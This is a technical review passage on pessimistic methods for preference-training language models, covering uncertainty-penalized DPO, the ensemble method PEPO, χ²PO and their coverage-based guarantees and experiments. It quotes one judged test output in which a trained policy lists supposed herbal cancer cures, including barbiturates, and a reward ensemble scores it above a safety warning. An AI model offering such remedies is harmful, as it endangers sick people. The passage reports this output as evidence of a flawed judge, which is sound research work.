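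DPO was a weak baseline here. It improved on the starting model by only 0.025, and Houliston and colleagues say it needed extensive tuning. A penalty that makes the early updates larger may have helped simply because the policy had learned too little. Since the 30% multiplicative penalty resembles raising $\beta$ from 0.6 to 0.78, plain DPO with $\beta = 0.78$ would have been a useful control. They tried 0.6 and 1.0 for the baseline and preferred 0.6, which is some evidence against this explanation, but they report no values in between.

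The choice of judge is a bigger problem. On one test prompt, a user asks which herbs can cure their cancer. The chosen response in the dataset warns against using herbs and scores 0.648. The policy with the 10% additive penalty lists supposed remedies, including artichokes, barbiturates and "Lampshade", and scores 3.125. All nine penalized policies score above the chosen response on this prompt. The ensemble's spread is only slightly larger for the list (0.272) than for the warning (0.249). This is only one prompt, but it shows that the ensemble can give a worse response a higher score, and that its spread can miss an obvious failure.

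It is also unclear which uncertainties went into training. Houliston and colleagues report an average standard deviation across the ensemble of 0.0391269987 for both the chosen and the rejected texts, with a difference only in the eleventh decimal place. The values match because they first converted each model's two scores into probabilities that sum to one. If a model gives the chosen text a probability of $p$, it gives the rejected text $1-p$, so the two probabilities always vary by the same amount across models. Centring the scores on the pair has the same effect.

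If training used these standard deviations, the additive margin would have been zero on every pair apart from rounding error, and the multiplicative scheme would have been DPO with a different $\beta$ for each pair. The paper doesn't specify whether training used the probabilities or the raw scores. The raw scores do have different spreads, but in the cancer example they are 0.249 and 0.246, so the margin would be only 0.003 before scaling. Either way, the test provides little evidence of how a lower confidence bound would perform when the two responses have substantially different uncertainties.

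## Ensembles of DPO-trained policies combined at generation

An uncertainty penalty inside the DPO loss usually needs reward models to supply the uncertainty. But every DPO policy already contains a reward estimate, its implicit reward, so an ensemble of DPO policies can replace the ensemble of reward models. Barla and colleagues build PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization) on this idea:

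1. Split the comparisons into $L$ disjoint parts of about equal size.
2. Train one policy on each part with a slightly modified DPO loss. The policies share a frozen language model and differ only in their low-rank adapters.
3. Answer prompts by generating from the pointwise minimum of the policies' probabilities.

They wanted a method that works without knowledge of the policy that generated the dataset's responses. Developers often lack that knowledge. For example, outsiders can't see the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to its responses in UltraFeedback.

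### From several policies to one

Call the trained policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_L$. Each one gives a response the implicit reward $\beta\log(\pi_\ell/\pi_{\rm ref})$, up to a constant per prompt. Because each policy learned from different comparisons, Barla and colleagues treat these as independent estimates of the true reward. For every response, they take the lowest:

$$r^-(x,y)=\beta\,\min_{\ell}\,\log\frac{\pi_\ell(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}.$$

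The best policy for this reward is the reference policy tilted by $r^-/\beta$. The exponential undoes the logarithm, $\pi_{\rm ref}$ cancels, and the result is

$$\pi_{\rm out}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\min_{\ell}\,\pi_\ell(y\mid x).$$

So developers can apply the worst-case reward without computing any rewards. The next table compares the minimum with two other ways to combine a pair of policies:

| | First response | Second response | Third response |
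|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Policy B | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Geometric mean, normalized | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Minimum, normalized | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

Policy A strongly favours the first response, but the minimum favours the second, to which both policies assign fairly high probability. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* that all three rules belong to one family of generalized means, with the minimum at the cautious extreme. The normalized minimum minimizes the largest ratio of its probability for a response to any policy's probability for that response. Here that ratio is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so no response's combined probability is more than about 1.67 times the lower of the two policies' probabilities for it.

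A geometric mean also solves the repaired worst-case objective, which takes one minimum for the whole policy instead of one per response.

When the policies are trained on disjoint parts of the data, a wrong label directly affects only one of them. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) uses the same construction to limit copying of copyrighted text. It splits the training data in two, trains a model on each half, and samples in proportion to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. If a copyrighted text appears only once in the data, one of the models was not trained on it and gives it very little probability, so the combined model does too. Splitting the data doesn't remove biases shared by all the parts. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4's ratings, so any feature that GPT-4 consistently overrates will bias all the policies.

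### A common zero for the policies

Taking the minimum compares implicit rewards across policies, so those rewards need a common zero, as the scores of reward models do. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses equal probability and the data contain only the first two. Policy A gives the three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Policy B also makes the first response twice as likely as the second, but its probabilities have drifted, as DPO allows, to 0.002, 0.001 and 0.997. The normalized minimum then gives the third response a probability of 97%, even though no rater saw it and policy A gives it only 10%.

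The theoretical version of PEPO corrects for this by subtracting from each policy's log-ratios their average over responses to the same prompt in the other policies' data. If those data contain the first two responses equally often, the correction raises all of B's values by the same large factor. The minimum then comes from A for the third response, and the output is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

However, the average requires other comparisons on the same prompt, which a new user prompt doesn't have. The faster version of PEPO used in the main experiments omits the correction, so a single degenerate policy could do more damage in that version than the theory suggests.

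### The shifted loss

The theory also needs the individual reward gaps to be cautious. Barla and colleagues therefore add a positive shift $s$ inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(g_\theta(x,y_w,y_l)+s\big).$$

The shift supplies part of the reward gap needed to fit the labels, so the policy learns a smaller gap. In the proof, the shift depends on how often raters compared the pair. If a response won $w$ of $n$ comparisons, plain DPO fits a win rate of $w/n$. The shift is chosen so that the policy's own gap corresponds to a win rate of $w/(n+2)$, as if two more raters had preferred the other response. For 8 wins in 10 comparisons, the win rate falls from 0.8 to 0.67 and the reward gap from $\log 4=1.39$ to $\log 2=0.69$.

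| Wins | Reward gap, plain DPO | Reward gap, shifted loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 1.39 | 1.29 |
| 8 of 10 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 2 of 2 | No finite value | 0 |
| 1 of 1 | No finite value | −0.69 |

The shift shrinks as evidence accumulates, as a measure of uncertainty should. But most datasets have only one label per pair, and training with the formula on such data would make the policy disfavour the chosen response.

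The formula also can't give pessimistic estimates for both responses at once. In the 8-of-10 example, the other response won twice, so the same rule would give it a gap of −1.61. But a policy with a gap of 0.69 in one direction must have a gap of −0.69 in the other. Barla and colleagues recognize that in an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, underestimating one response's chance of winning means overestimating the other's.

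Another formulation in their paper gets around it by allowing ties. With a tie weight $t$, the first response wins with probability

$$\frac{e^{g/2}}{e^{g/2}+e^{-g/2}+t},$$

so both responses can have a low chance of winning. Fitting this model to labels without ties has the opposite effect on the gap, however. With $t=1$, 8 wins in 10 give a gap of 2.12, larger than plain DPO's. A separate penalty on responses that are likely to tie has to lower the estimate again at generation. If the penalty is the same for every response, it disappears when the probabilities are normalized.

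In practice, Barla and colleagues use a constant of 0.1 for every pair and report no substantial difference when they vary it. This is unsurprising because, at $\beta=0.1$, a constant shift of 0.1 moves the log-ratio difference at which training stops by only 1, for example from 50 to 49. The trained policies are almost ordinary DPO policies, so nearly all of PEPO's pessimism must come from how it combines them.

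### Sampling whole responses

Normalizing the minimum requires a sum over every possible response, which is impossible for text. Rejection sampling avoids the sum. The sampler draws a complete response from a proposal policy, which can be one of the trained policies, and accepts it with probability

$$\frac{\min_\ell \pi_\ell(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm prop}(y\mid x)}.$$

If the sampler rejects the response, it draws again. With policy A from the table as the proposal, it accepts the first response a third of the time (0.2/0.6) and always accepts the other two. Overall it accepts $0.6\times\tfrac13+0.3+0.1=60\%$ of draws, and the accepted responses have exactly the right proportions of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.

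The acceptance rate equals the sum, over all responses, of the lowest probability any policy assigns to each, so it measures how much the policies overlap. At a 60% acceptance rate, eight draws give more than a 99% chance of an answer. Long responses are much less likely to be accepted. If a second policy makes every token of a 200-token response 5% less likely than the proposal does, the sampler accepts that response about once in every 28,000 times it is drawn.

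Barla and colleagues suggest that the model could reply "I do not know" if the sampler fails too many times. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) has a similar rule for a group of models, some of which may be unsafe. It samples a response from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities the models assign to that response, divided by the average over all the models. After a set number of rejections, the method abstains. With $s=1$, its accepted responses follow the same normalized minimum as PEPO's.

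Abstaining makes sense when policies disagree about what is true or safe, but they can also disagree about wording, which alone could cause repeated rejections in a long answer. In PEPO's experiments, the acceptance rate collapsed as training continued and the policies diverged. A model that abstained by this rule might say "I do not know" more often simply because its developers had trained it longer.

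### Sampling token by token

The faster alternative applies the minimum at every token. For each possible next token, the sampler takes the lowest probability that any policy gives it, then rescales the results to sum to one. This sum is easy to compute because it covers only the vocabulary. In their large-scale experiments, Barla and colleagues always choose the most likely token. Rescaling doesn't affect that choice, so the output at each step is the token with the highest minimum probability.

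Taking the minimum at each token can give a very different distribution from taking it over whole responses. Suppose both policies begin an answer with "Take" 60% of the time and "Rest" 40%. After "Take", policy A writes "aspirin" 90% of the time and "ibuprofen" 10%, and policy B does the reverse.

| Answer | Policy A | Policy B | Minimum over whole answers, normalized | Token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
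| Take aspirin | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Take ibuprofen | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Rest | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.40 |

Taking the minimum over whole answers strongly favours "Rest", the only answer on which the policies agree. Taking it token by token gives an answer starting with "Take" 60% of the time, because the policies disagree later, when the first token is already fixed. Rescaling the second-token probabilities to sum to one also hides how little the policies overlap there.

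Chan and colleagues measured this effect with GPT-2, though for the product of two distributions instead of the minimum. They combined the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is" to find people who are both. Across 200 completions, the product of whole-string probabilities had a correlation of 0.96 with the probabilities GPT-2 gave when prompted directly for a favourite physicist and author. The token-by-token product had a correlation of only 0.09. It put too much probability on completions such as "a great guy", whose individual words are plausible after either prompt, and too little on "Carl Sagan".

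Sequential Monte Carlo is a compromise. It extends many partial responses in parallel, weights each by how well the combined models support it, and periodically replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones. With enough partial responses, the samples approach the whole-string distribution. Chan and colleagues found that using more partial responses can improve results on text generation tasks, but it also takes more computation.

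Barla and colleagues prove that the token version of PEPO still gives pessimistic reward estimates. The policy with the lowest probability can change from token to token, so summing the token minima never gives a higher reward than using one minimum for the whole response. They don't bound how far below the true reward these estimates might fall, so their main theorem doesn't cover the version they test at scale.

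### Win rates over training

Barla and colleagues ran their main experiments on UltraFeedback with four supervised fine-tuned models (Llama 3.1 8B, Zephyr 7B, Mistral 7B and Yi 34B). The version of UltraFeedback they used has four responses per prompt from different language models. The response GPT-4 rated highest is the chosen response, and one of the other three is the rejected response. They trained PEPO with two, three and four policies, and used $\beta=0.1$ for both PEPO and DPO. After every epoch, they generated answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, and Llama 3 70B judged these against the starting model's answers.

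DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then fell sharply with all four models. PEPO's levelled off and stayed higher. PEPO improved on DPO more for Llama and Yi, which were stronger to begin with, than for Mistral and Zephyr.

For two of the models, they also compared each method at its best epoch. One baseline is chi-squared preference optimization (χ²PO), a DPO variant that penalizes large departures from the reference policy more heavily.

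| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: best win rate (%) | Mistral 7B: best win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PEPO | 76.1 | 87.2 |
| χ²PO | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| DPO | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| DPO+SFT | 69.7 | 72.4 |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's 6.8-point lead over DPO on Llama is unlikely to be chance, while its 1.9-point lead on Mistral could be. Every run used the same random seed, so the standard errors don't include variation between training runs. Choosing the best epoch on the test prompts also inflates every method's score.

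DPO+SFT scored surprisingly low on Mistral, almost 13 points below plain DPO. This is probably because Barla and colleagues applied the supervised term to both the chosen and the rejected responses, to imitate the policy that produced the data, while Liu and colleagues recommend applying it only to the chosen ones. The model was therefore also trained to write the responses that GPT-4 rated lower, which makes this a weak test of DPO+SFT as developers normally use it.

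PEPO's biggest practical advantage may be its stability after the best epoch, because a developer may not know when to stop DPO. Higher losses on held-out comparisons again went with better win rates, and stopping at the lowest loss selected a worse policy. Barla and colleagues conclude that early stopping isn't an option, since developers can't monitor the quality of responses during training. This seems too strong, because their evaluation takes about half an hour on one GPU, and a developer could run a similar test on separate prompts after each epoch.

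The comparison by epoch also favours PEPO because its policies take fewer training steps per epoch. Each policy in the ensemble trains on only its own part of the data, and every run uses batches of 64 pairs, so with four policies, each takes a quarter as many steps per epoch as DPO. After 12 epochs, each has taken as many steps as DPO takes in three. Each policy has still trained on its own comparisons 12 times, so it has had as much opportunity to memorize them, but some of PEPO's stability could come from slower training. Plotting the win rate against training steps, or testing one of the policies alone, would help to separate the effect of slower training from that of the minimum.

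### Which sampler works better

In a smaller test on Llama 3.1 8B, Barla and colleagues trained the ensemble's policies with DPO and compared two ways of generating from them:

| Generation | Epoch 1 (%) | Epoch 2 (%) | Epoch 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 72.7 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| Token by token | 67.8 | 65.4 | 65.3 |

Rejection sampling did better at every epoch, but Barla and colleagues had replaced the minimum with the average probability minus a multiple of the standard deviation across policies, to avoid constant rejections. Their guarantee still holds if the multiplier is $\sqrt{L-1}$, where $L$ is the number of policies, because the result is then never above the minimum. For two policies, it equals the minimum.

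A multiplier of 0.1 worked better. For the two policies in the first table, it gives normalized probabilities of 0.40, 0.41 and 0.20, almost the same as a plain average, and the sampler accepts 96% of draws instead of 60%. With the true minimum, rejection sampling had a win rate of 67.8% early in training, about the same as the token version. The gain in the table therefore seems to come from being less cautious, not from sampling whole responses. This weakens the case for a method based on pessimism, although the test covers only three epochs and caution may matter more later in training.

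### Tests with a few possible answers

Small simulated problems allow a cleaner comparison because the best answer is known. In one, a single prompt has three possible answers. The second is best, with an average reward of 1.5 compared with 1 for the others, and makes up 93% of the responses in the data. When the reference policy matched the data, both PEPO and χ²PO beat DPO.

Barla and colleagues then changed the reference policy to give 99.95% of its probability to one of the worse answers. PEPO still found the best answer if it had enough data, but χ²PO failed. χ²PO treats answers that are rare under the reference policy as uncertain, so it discounted the high reward of an answer that the data covered well. DPO sometimes overestimated one of the worse answers because the data contained few examples of them.

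This supports the claim that PEPO does not need a reference policy that resembles the data. But the result depends on a very small $\beta$ of 0.001, which makes the reference policy almost irrelevant to the objective. At the more usual 0.1, even the optimal policy for the true average rewards would choose the best answer less than 4% of the time, because the penalty for deviating from this reference policy would outweigh a reward advantage of 0.5.

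A second simulation, with 20 possible answers, varied the number of policies. PEPO found the best answer with every ensemble size and all five random seeds. Three policies worked best, and larger ensembles learned more slowly. Each additional policy makes the minimum more cautious and leaves less data for the others. Barla and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest ensemble that makes the reward estimates reliably pessimistic. They suggest that training the policies on overlapping parts of the data might use it more efficiently, but they didn't test this.

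### What PEPO costs to train and run

Training the ensemble takes about as much total computation as one DPO run with the same number of epochs, because each policy trains on only part of the data. The policies can train in parallel without communicating. With one GPU per policy, an epoch for the Llama model took 0.90 hours for four policies and 3.61 hours for a single policy trained on all the data. Each adapter adds only 0.5% to 1.5% to the model's parameters, so four adapters take up little memory beyond the shared model.

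Generation is where PEPO becomes expensive. These are the times to generate and judge answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts with the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Generation | Time | Draws per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Token by token | 0.5 hours (GH200 GPU) or 1.25 hours (A100 GPU) | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, average minus 0.1 standard deviations | About 4 hours | About 1.2 |
| Rejection sampling, minimum | About 80 hours (A100 GPU) | About 16, the limit |

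On the same type of GPU, exact sampling took 64 times as long as the token version. Even the token version runs the shared model once per adapter for every token, so four policies need roughly four times as much computation as one. This extra computation is needed for every response, whereas e-DPO needs its ensemble only during training.

PEPO also produces several adapters instead of a single model, so developers have to distribute them all with software that combines their probabilities. Any later training stage designed for a single policy would need changes. Developers could train another model to imitate the ensemble's responses, but this would add a training stage, and the new model might not reproduce the ensemble's caution on unfamiliar prompts.

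## What the robustness guarantees prove and assume

PEPO requires extra computation, but it has a theorem showing that its policy's shortfall relative to any policy the data cover well shrinks as the dataset grows. Theorems about the other methods are often weaker. Some show only that the loss has a finite optimum, so training has a point to converge to. Others show that the trained policy has the best possible worst-case performance over a set of rewards.

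| Method | Finite optimum with one label per pair | Best worst case over a set of rewards | Bound on the shortfall in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | No | No | Only if the data cover every policy |
| d-DPO | Yes | No | No |
| dp-DPO | Yes | Yes, near one reward model | No |
| e-DPO | Yes | Not proved for several reward models | No |
| p-DPO | Yes | Yes, over rewards that fit the data | Yes, as a form of DPO+SFT |
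| DPO+SFT on chosen responses | No | Yes, with a charge for poor fit | Yes |
| Lower confidence bound in the DPO loss | No | No | Yes, for linear rewards |
| Chi-squared preference optimization (χ²PO) | Yes, by clipping | No | Yes |
| PEPO | No | Yes, over its policies' implicit rewards | Yes, for finite tables |

The worst-case results for dp-DPO, p-DPO and DPO+SFT assume the convexity condition that allows the maximum and minimum to be swapped. None of the three guarantees implies another. d-DPO has finite targets but no control over unseen text. PEPO's loss can have infinite gaps, so its theorem covers only policies whose implicit gaps are at most twice the largest possible reward. Fisch and colleagues argue that a family of reward models is likely to include a reasonable proxy for people's preferences, but they don't prove how this depends on the amount of data.

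### Measuring coverage

Bounds on the shortfall depend on how often the dataset contains the responses that a policy would give. Write $\pi_{\rm data}$ for the policy that wrote the dataset's responses, which may not be the reference policy. For one prompt, the single-policy concentrability of a policy $\pi$ is

$$C^\pi=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\rm data}(y\mid x)}.$$

With several prompts, it is the average over them. All-policy concentrability is the largest value that any policy has. Suppose the data source writes three responses with probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01:

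| Policy | $C^\pi$ |
|---|---|
| Same as the data source | 1 |
| First two responses, half the time each | 1.01 |
| Always the first response | 2 |
| All three equally often | 11.6 |
| Always the third response | 100 |

All-policy concentrability is 100 because the data barely cover one response. If that response had a probability of one in a million, all-policy concentrability would be a million, but the concentrability of a policy that always gives the first response would still be about 2.

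Single-policy concentrability can be small even when a language model has an astronomical number of possible responses. It is 10 for a policy that writes only the best tenth of the data source's responses, in their original proportions, but $10^{60}$ for a policy that always writes one response that the data source produces with probability $10^{-60}$.

### Why a low estimate needs less coverage

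Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's true value and $\hat J(\pi)$ its value under an estimated reward. Training picks the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest $\hat J$. Its shortfall against a comparison policy $\pi^*$ is

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)}_{\text{underestimate of }\pi^*}+\underbrace{\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{choice}}+\underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{overestimate of }\hat\pi}.$$

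1. The choice term is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest estimated value.
2. If the estimated reward is below the true reward for every response, the overestimate term isn't positive either.
3. The shortfall is then at most the underestimate of $\pi^*$.
4. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that underestimate is at most $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$ times the root-mean-square error of the reward on the data.

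If the reward estimate is not reliably low, the overestimate term remains in the bound. This term depends on the learned policy $\hat\pi$, which could be any policy, so the bound has to use all-policy concentrability. Comparisons provide information only about differences in reward, so proofs for preference data apply the argument to rewards measured against a baseline.

Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, but their estimated rewards are 0.9, 0.6 and 1.5. The third estimate is badly wrong because few comparisons include that response. A method that chooses the highest estimate picks the third response and gets a true reward 1 lower than the best available. Subtracting uncertainties of 0.2, 0.2 and 2 gives 0.7, 0.4 and −0.5, all below the true rewards, so a cautious method picks the first response. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) concludes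 more generally that the guaranteed bound on the loss depends only on how much the method underestimates the best policy. However, if the third response were really the best, the cautious method would miss it.

### Where the argument comes from

The argument comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies on a fixed record of past decisions. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Rashidinejad and colleagues proved in 2021 that finite single-policy concentrability is necessary and sufficient in this setting. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to this concentrability, and if it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that collected the data.

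Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) applied pessimism to human comparisons. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) summarize that paper's results in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. For policies built linearly from known features, PPO and DPO depend on all-policy concentrability, while a pessimistic algorithm depends only on how well the data cover the comparison policy. Zhan and colleagues (2023) extended the idea beyond linear models by taking the worst reward in a confidence region. Liu and colleagues note that Zhan and colleagues also mentioned a max-min objective like the one behind DPO+SFT, but gave no bound for it.

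*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) takes a more direct approach by subtracting an uncertainty term from a reward fitted by maximum likelihood, which again leads to the lower-confidence-bound policy.

### The bound for DPO+SFT

Theorem 5.3 of Liu and colleagues assumes that all rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and that the reward class contains the true reward. With $N$ comparisons, $\beta=1/\sqrt N$ and a suitable $\eta$, the shortfall against $\pi^*$ is at most

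$$\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\left[\frac{\sqrt6}{4}\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota+\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})\right]$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\iota$ is the square root of $\log(M/\delta)$, where $M$ is the number of reward functions needed to approximate the whole class closely.

The coverage coefficient $C$ compares errors instead of probabilities. For each reward in the class, it divides the average error in the reward gap under $\pi^*$ by the root-mean-square error on the training pairs, then takes the largest ratio. For example, if every reward in the class depended only on length, the training pairs could cover a response that appears in none of them. When the baseline policy is the data source, Cauchy–Schwarz gives $C^2\le C^{\pi^*}$.

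The bound is very loose. In the three-response example, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the failure probability is 5%, and the comparison policy always gives the first response. The data source also serves as the baseline and reference policy. No policy can lose more than 1, so the bound is informative only once it falls below 1, which takes about 26,500 preference comparisons. Reaching 0.1 takes about 3.6 million.

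Widening the reward range by raising $R$ from 1 to 5 multiplies the main term by about 1,600, so the same guarantee requires about 2.6 million times as many comparisons. This is because the better response wins almost every comparison when the reward gap is large, which makes the size of the gap hard to measure from labels. Huang and colleagues call this exponential dependence on $R$ intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model.

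### Charging the policy for poor coverage

Huang and colleagues' method, χ²PO, is almost a one-line change to DPO. Where DPO uses $\log z$, with $z=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\rm ref}$, it uses $z+\log z$. The extra $z$ corresponds to a second penalty in the RLHF objective, $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\rm ref})=\frac12\left(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y\mid x)}\right]-1\right).$$

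If the reference policy generated the data, the expectation is exactly $C^\pi$, so the penalty is larger for policies that the data covers poorly. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward's typical error on the data. A policy can gain at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$ from errors in the reward, while the penalty subtracts $\beta C^\pi/2$. The difference is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$ whatever the policy's coverage, so the overestimate term stays small without an explicit uncertainty estimate.

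Huang and colleagues give an example in which a common response has a reward of 0.5, one rare response a reward of 1, and everything else a reward of 0. The reward class contains the true reward and a copy that swaps the good rare response with a bad one. With 1,000 pairs, neither rare response appears in the data about 14% of the time, and training may then select the wrong reward. At $\beta=0.05$ the resulting policies are very different:

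| Response | True reward | Estimated reward | Reference (%) | DPO (%) | χ²PO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 4 | 99 |
| Rare, good | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare, bad | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 96 | 0.5 |
| Rest | 0 | 0 | 49.9 | 0 | 0 |

Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 prevents DPO's failure in this example and gives the common response a probability of 91%. But as the number of pairs $n$ grows, the smallest safe $\beta$ for DPO falls only like $1/\log n$, while for χ²PO it can fall like $1/\sqrt n$. DPO therefore has to keep the policy close to the reference policy even when there is enough data to justify larger changes.

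DPO+SFT fails on this example too. The optimal policies for the two rewards give equal probability to every response in the data, so the supervised term is the same for both. The average of the two rewards, which would make the swap valid, isn't in the class. Huang and colleagues conclude that DPO+SFT is insufficient to mitigate overoptimization. The example proves that the guarantee for DPO+SFT can fail without convexity. It doesn't show that the method fails in practice, because a class of two rewards is very different from a language model.

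Theorem 3.1 of Huang and colleagues bounds χ²PO's shortfall by a constant times

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class and $V$ limits their implicit reward gaps. The class must contain the optimal policy for the modified objective, but it doesn't have to be convex. The loss also clips gaps at $2R$, so widening a gap beyond that brings no benefit. This rate requires a $\beta$ chosen for the comparison policy's coverage, which developers don't know. Without that knowledge, $C^{\pi^*}$ replaces its square root.

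The penalty also limits how much the policy can improve. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of roughly 11, which is similar to the limit for picking the best of 11 samples. Under the KL penalty alone, the factor can be as high as 22,000.

Huang and colleagues tested χ²PO on Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. The win rates are averages over three random seeds:

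| β | Passes over the data | χ²PO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χ²PO is much harder to ruin with a small $\beta$ or too much training. At each method's best setting, however, the difference is 0.7 points, well within the error. A developer who already tunes DPO carefully would gain little on this evidence.

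### The bound for PEPO

Theorem 3.3 of Barla and colleagues covers a finite table of $X$ prompts and $A$ responses. Up to logarithmic factors and powers of $R$, PEPO's shortfall is at most the smaller of

$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}e^R X A^2}{N}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{C_\infty\,e^R X A^2}{\beta N},$$

where $C_\infty$ is the largest ratio of $\pi^*$ to $\pi_{\rm data}$ for any response. The second expression shrinks faster with more data. The KL penalty makes this possible because it curves the objective around its peak, so a small error in the policy costs only about the square of that error. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves a similar fast rate when the objective uses the forward KL instead.

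PEPO's shortfall includes the KL penalty, while the other two bounds concern reward alone. The next table shows how the number of comparisons needed for a fixed shortfall grows. It uses the slower PEPO rate and ignores logarithms and powers of $R$.

| | DPO+SFT | χ²PO | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | $(C^{\pi^*})^2$ | $C^{\pi^*}$ if β is tuned to it, otherwise $(C^{\pi^*})^2$ | $C^{\pi^*}$ |
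| Reward range | $e^{4R}$ | $e^{4R}$ | $e^R$ |
| Responses per prompt, in a table | $A$ | $A$ | $A^2$ |
| Policy class | Optimal policies for a convex reward class | Any class containing the optimal policy | All policies on a finite table |
| Data source | Must cover a baseline that developers can sample | Must be the reference policy | Can be unknown |

In their comparison, Barla and colleagues give DPO+SFT a dependence of $(C^{\pi^*})^4$. This seems too high, because it treats $C$ as equal to $C^{\pi^*}$ instead of $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}}$, and a footnote in the same paper gives $(C^{\pi^*})^2$.

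Developers can use DPO+SFT without knowing the data source, despite the argument that it requires this knowledge. Its theorem assumes an exact average over the baseline's responses, but in practice developers need only samples, which the chosen responses supply. The data always cover the chosen responses, since no response can be more than twice as common among them as in the data source's output. χ²PO has a stricter requirement because its penalty uses the reference policy's probabilities to measure coverage.

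### How far PEPO's theorem is from its experiments

PEPO's theorem requires an ensemble of

$$L=\left\lceil\tfrac72\log\frac{XA^2}{\delta}\right\rceil$$

policies. With one prompt, three responses and a 5% failure probability, that is 19, while the language-model experiments used two to four. With the $10^{47}$ possible ten-word responses from earlier, it would be about 770. The number of comparisons is an even bigger problem, because $A^2$ would then be $10^{94}$.

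The ensemble has to be large enough that, for every response, at least one policy gives a low estimate. The formula corresponds to each policy independently having about a 25% chance of doing so. With four policies, none would then give a low estimate for a given response 32% of the time. With 19 policies, this would happen 0.4% of the time. Real ensembles may do better. If errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, four policies would all be too high only 6% of the time.

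The proof also assumes that the dataset contains repeats of each comparison, split evenly among the policies, which is impossible with one label per pair. The theorem therefore explains why taking the minimum could work, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the language models that Barla and colleagues trained.

### When the reference policy did not write the data

The bounds explain why χ²PO failed and PEPO succeeded in the simulation with three answers. The policy that always gives the best answer has a concentrability of 1.08, while all-policy concentrability is 33 because the data source gave one of the worse answers only 3% of the time.

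The reference policy gave the best answer only 0.025% of the time, so a policy that always gives it has a concentrability of 4,000. Even at the experiment's tiny $\beta$ of 0.001, that policy's chi-squared penalty is 2.0, four times its reward advantage of 0.5. With the true average rewards, χ²PO's optimal policy would still give the best answer only about 12% of the time.

Barla and colleagues leave open whether a DPO-like method can have a single-policy guarantee for general policy classes when the data source is unknown.

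### What no offline method can avoid

Pessimism removes the need for data that covers bad policies, but the data must still cover a good one. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reports that this condition, called single-policy concentrability, is necessary as well as sufficient for KL-regularized problems of this kind.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that any method that learns only from pairs written by a fixed starting policy needs, in the worst case, at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons to learn the target policy's parameters to within $\varepsilon$, where $C$ is a related coverage number. DPO that collects newly labelled responses from the current policy in each round needs only about $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$, because each round improves the coverage. At $\varepsilon=0.01$,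 ignoring constants, DPO needs $4.6C$ comparisons this way instead of $10{,}000C$. The faster rate assumes large enough batches and labels that follow the true preferences.

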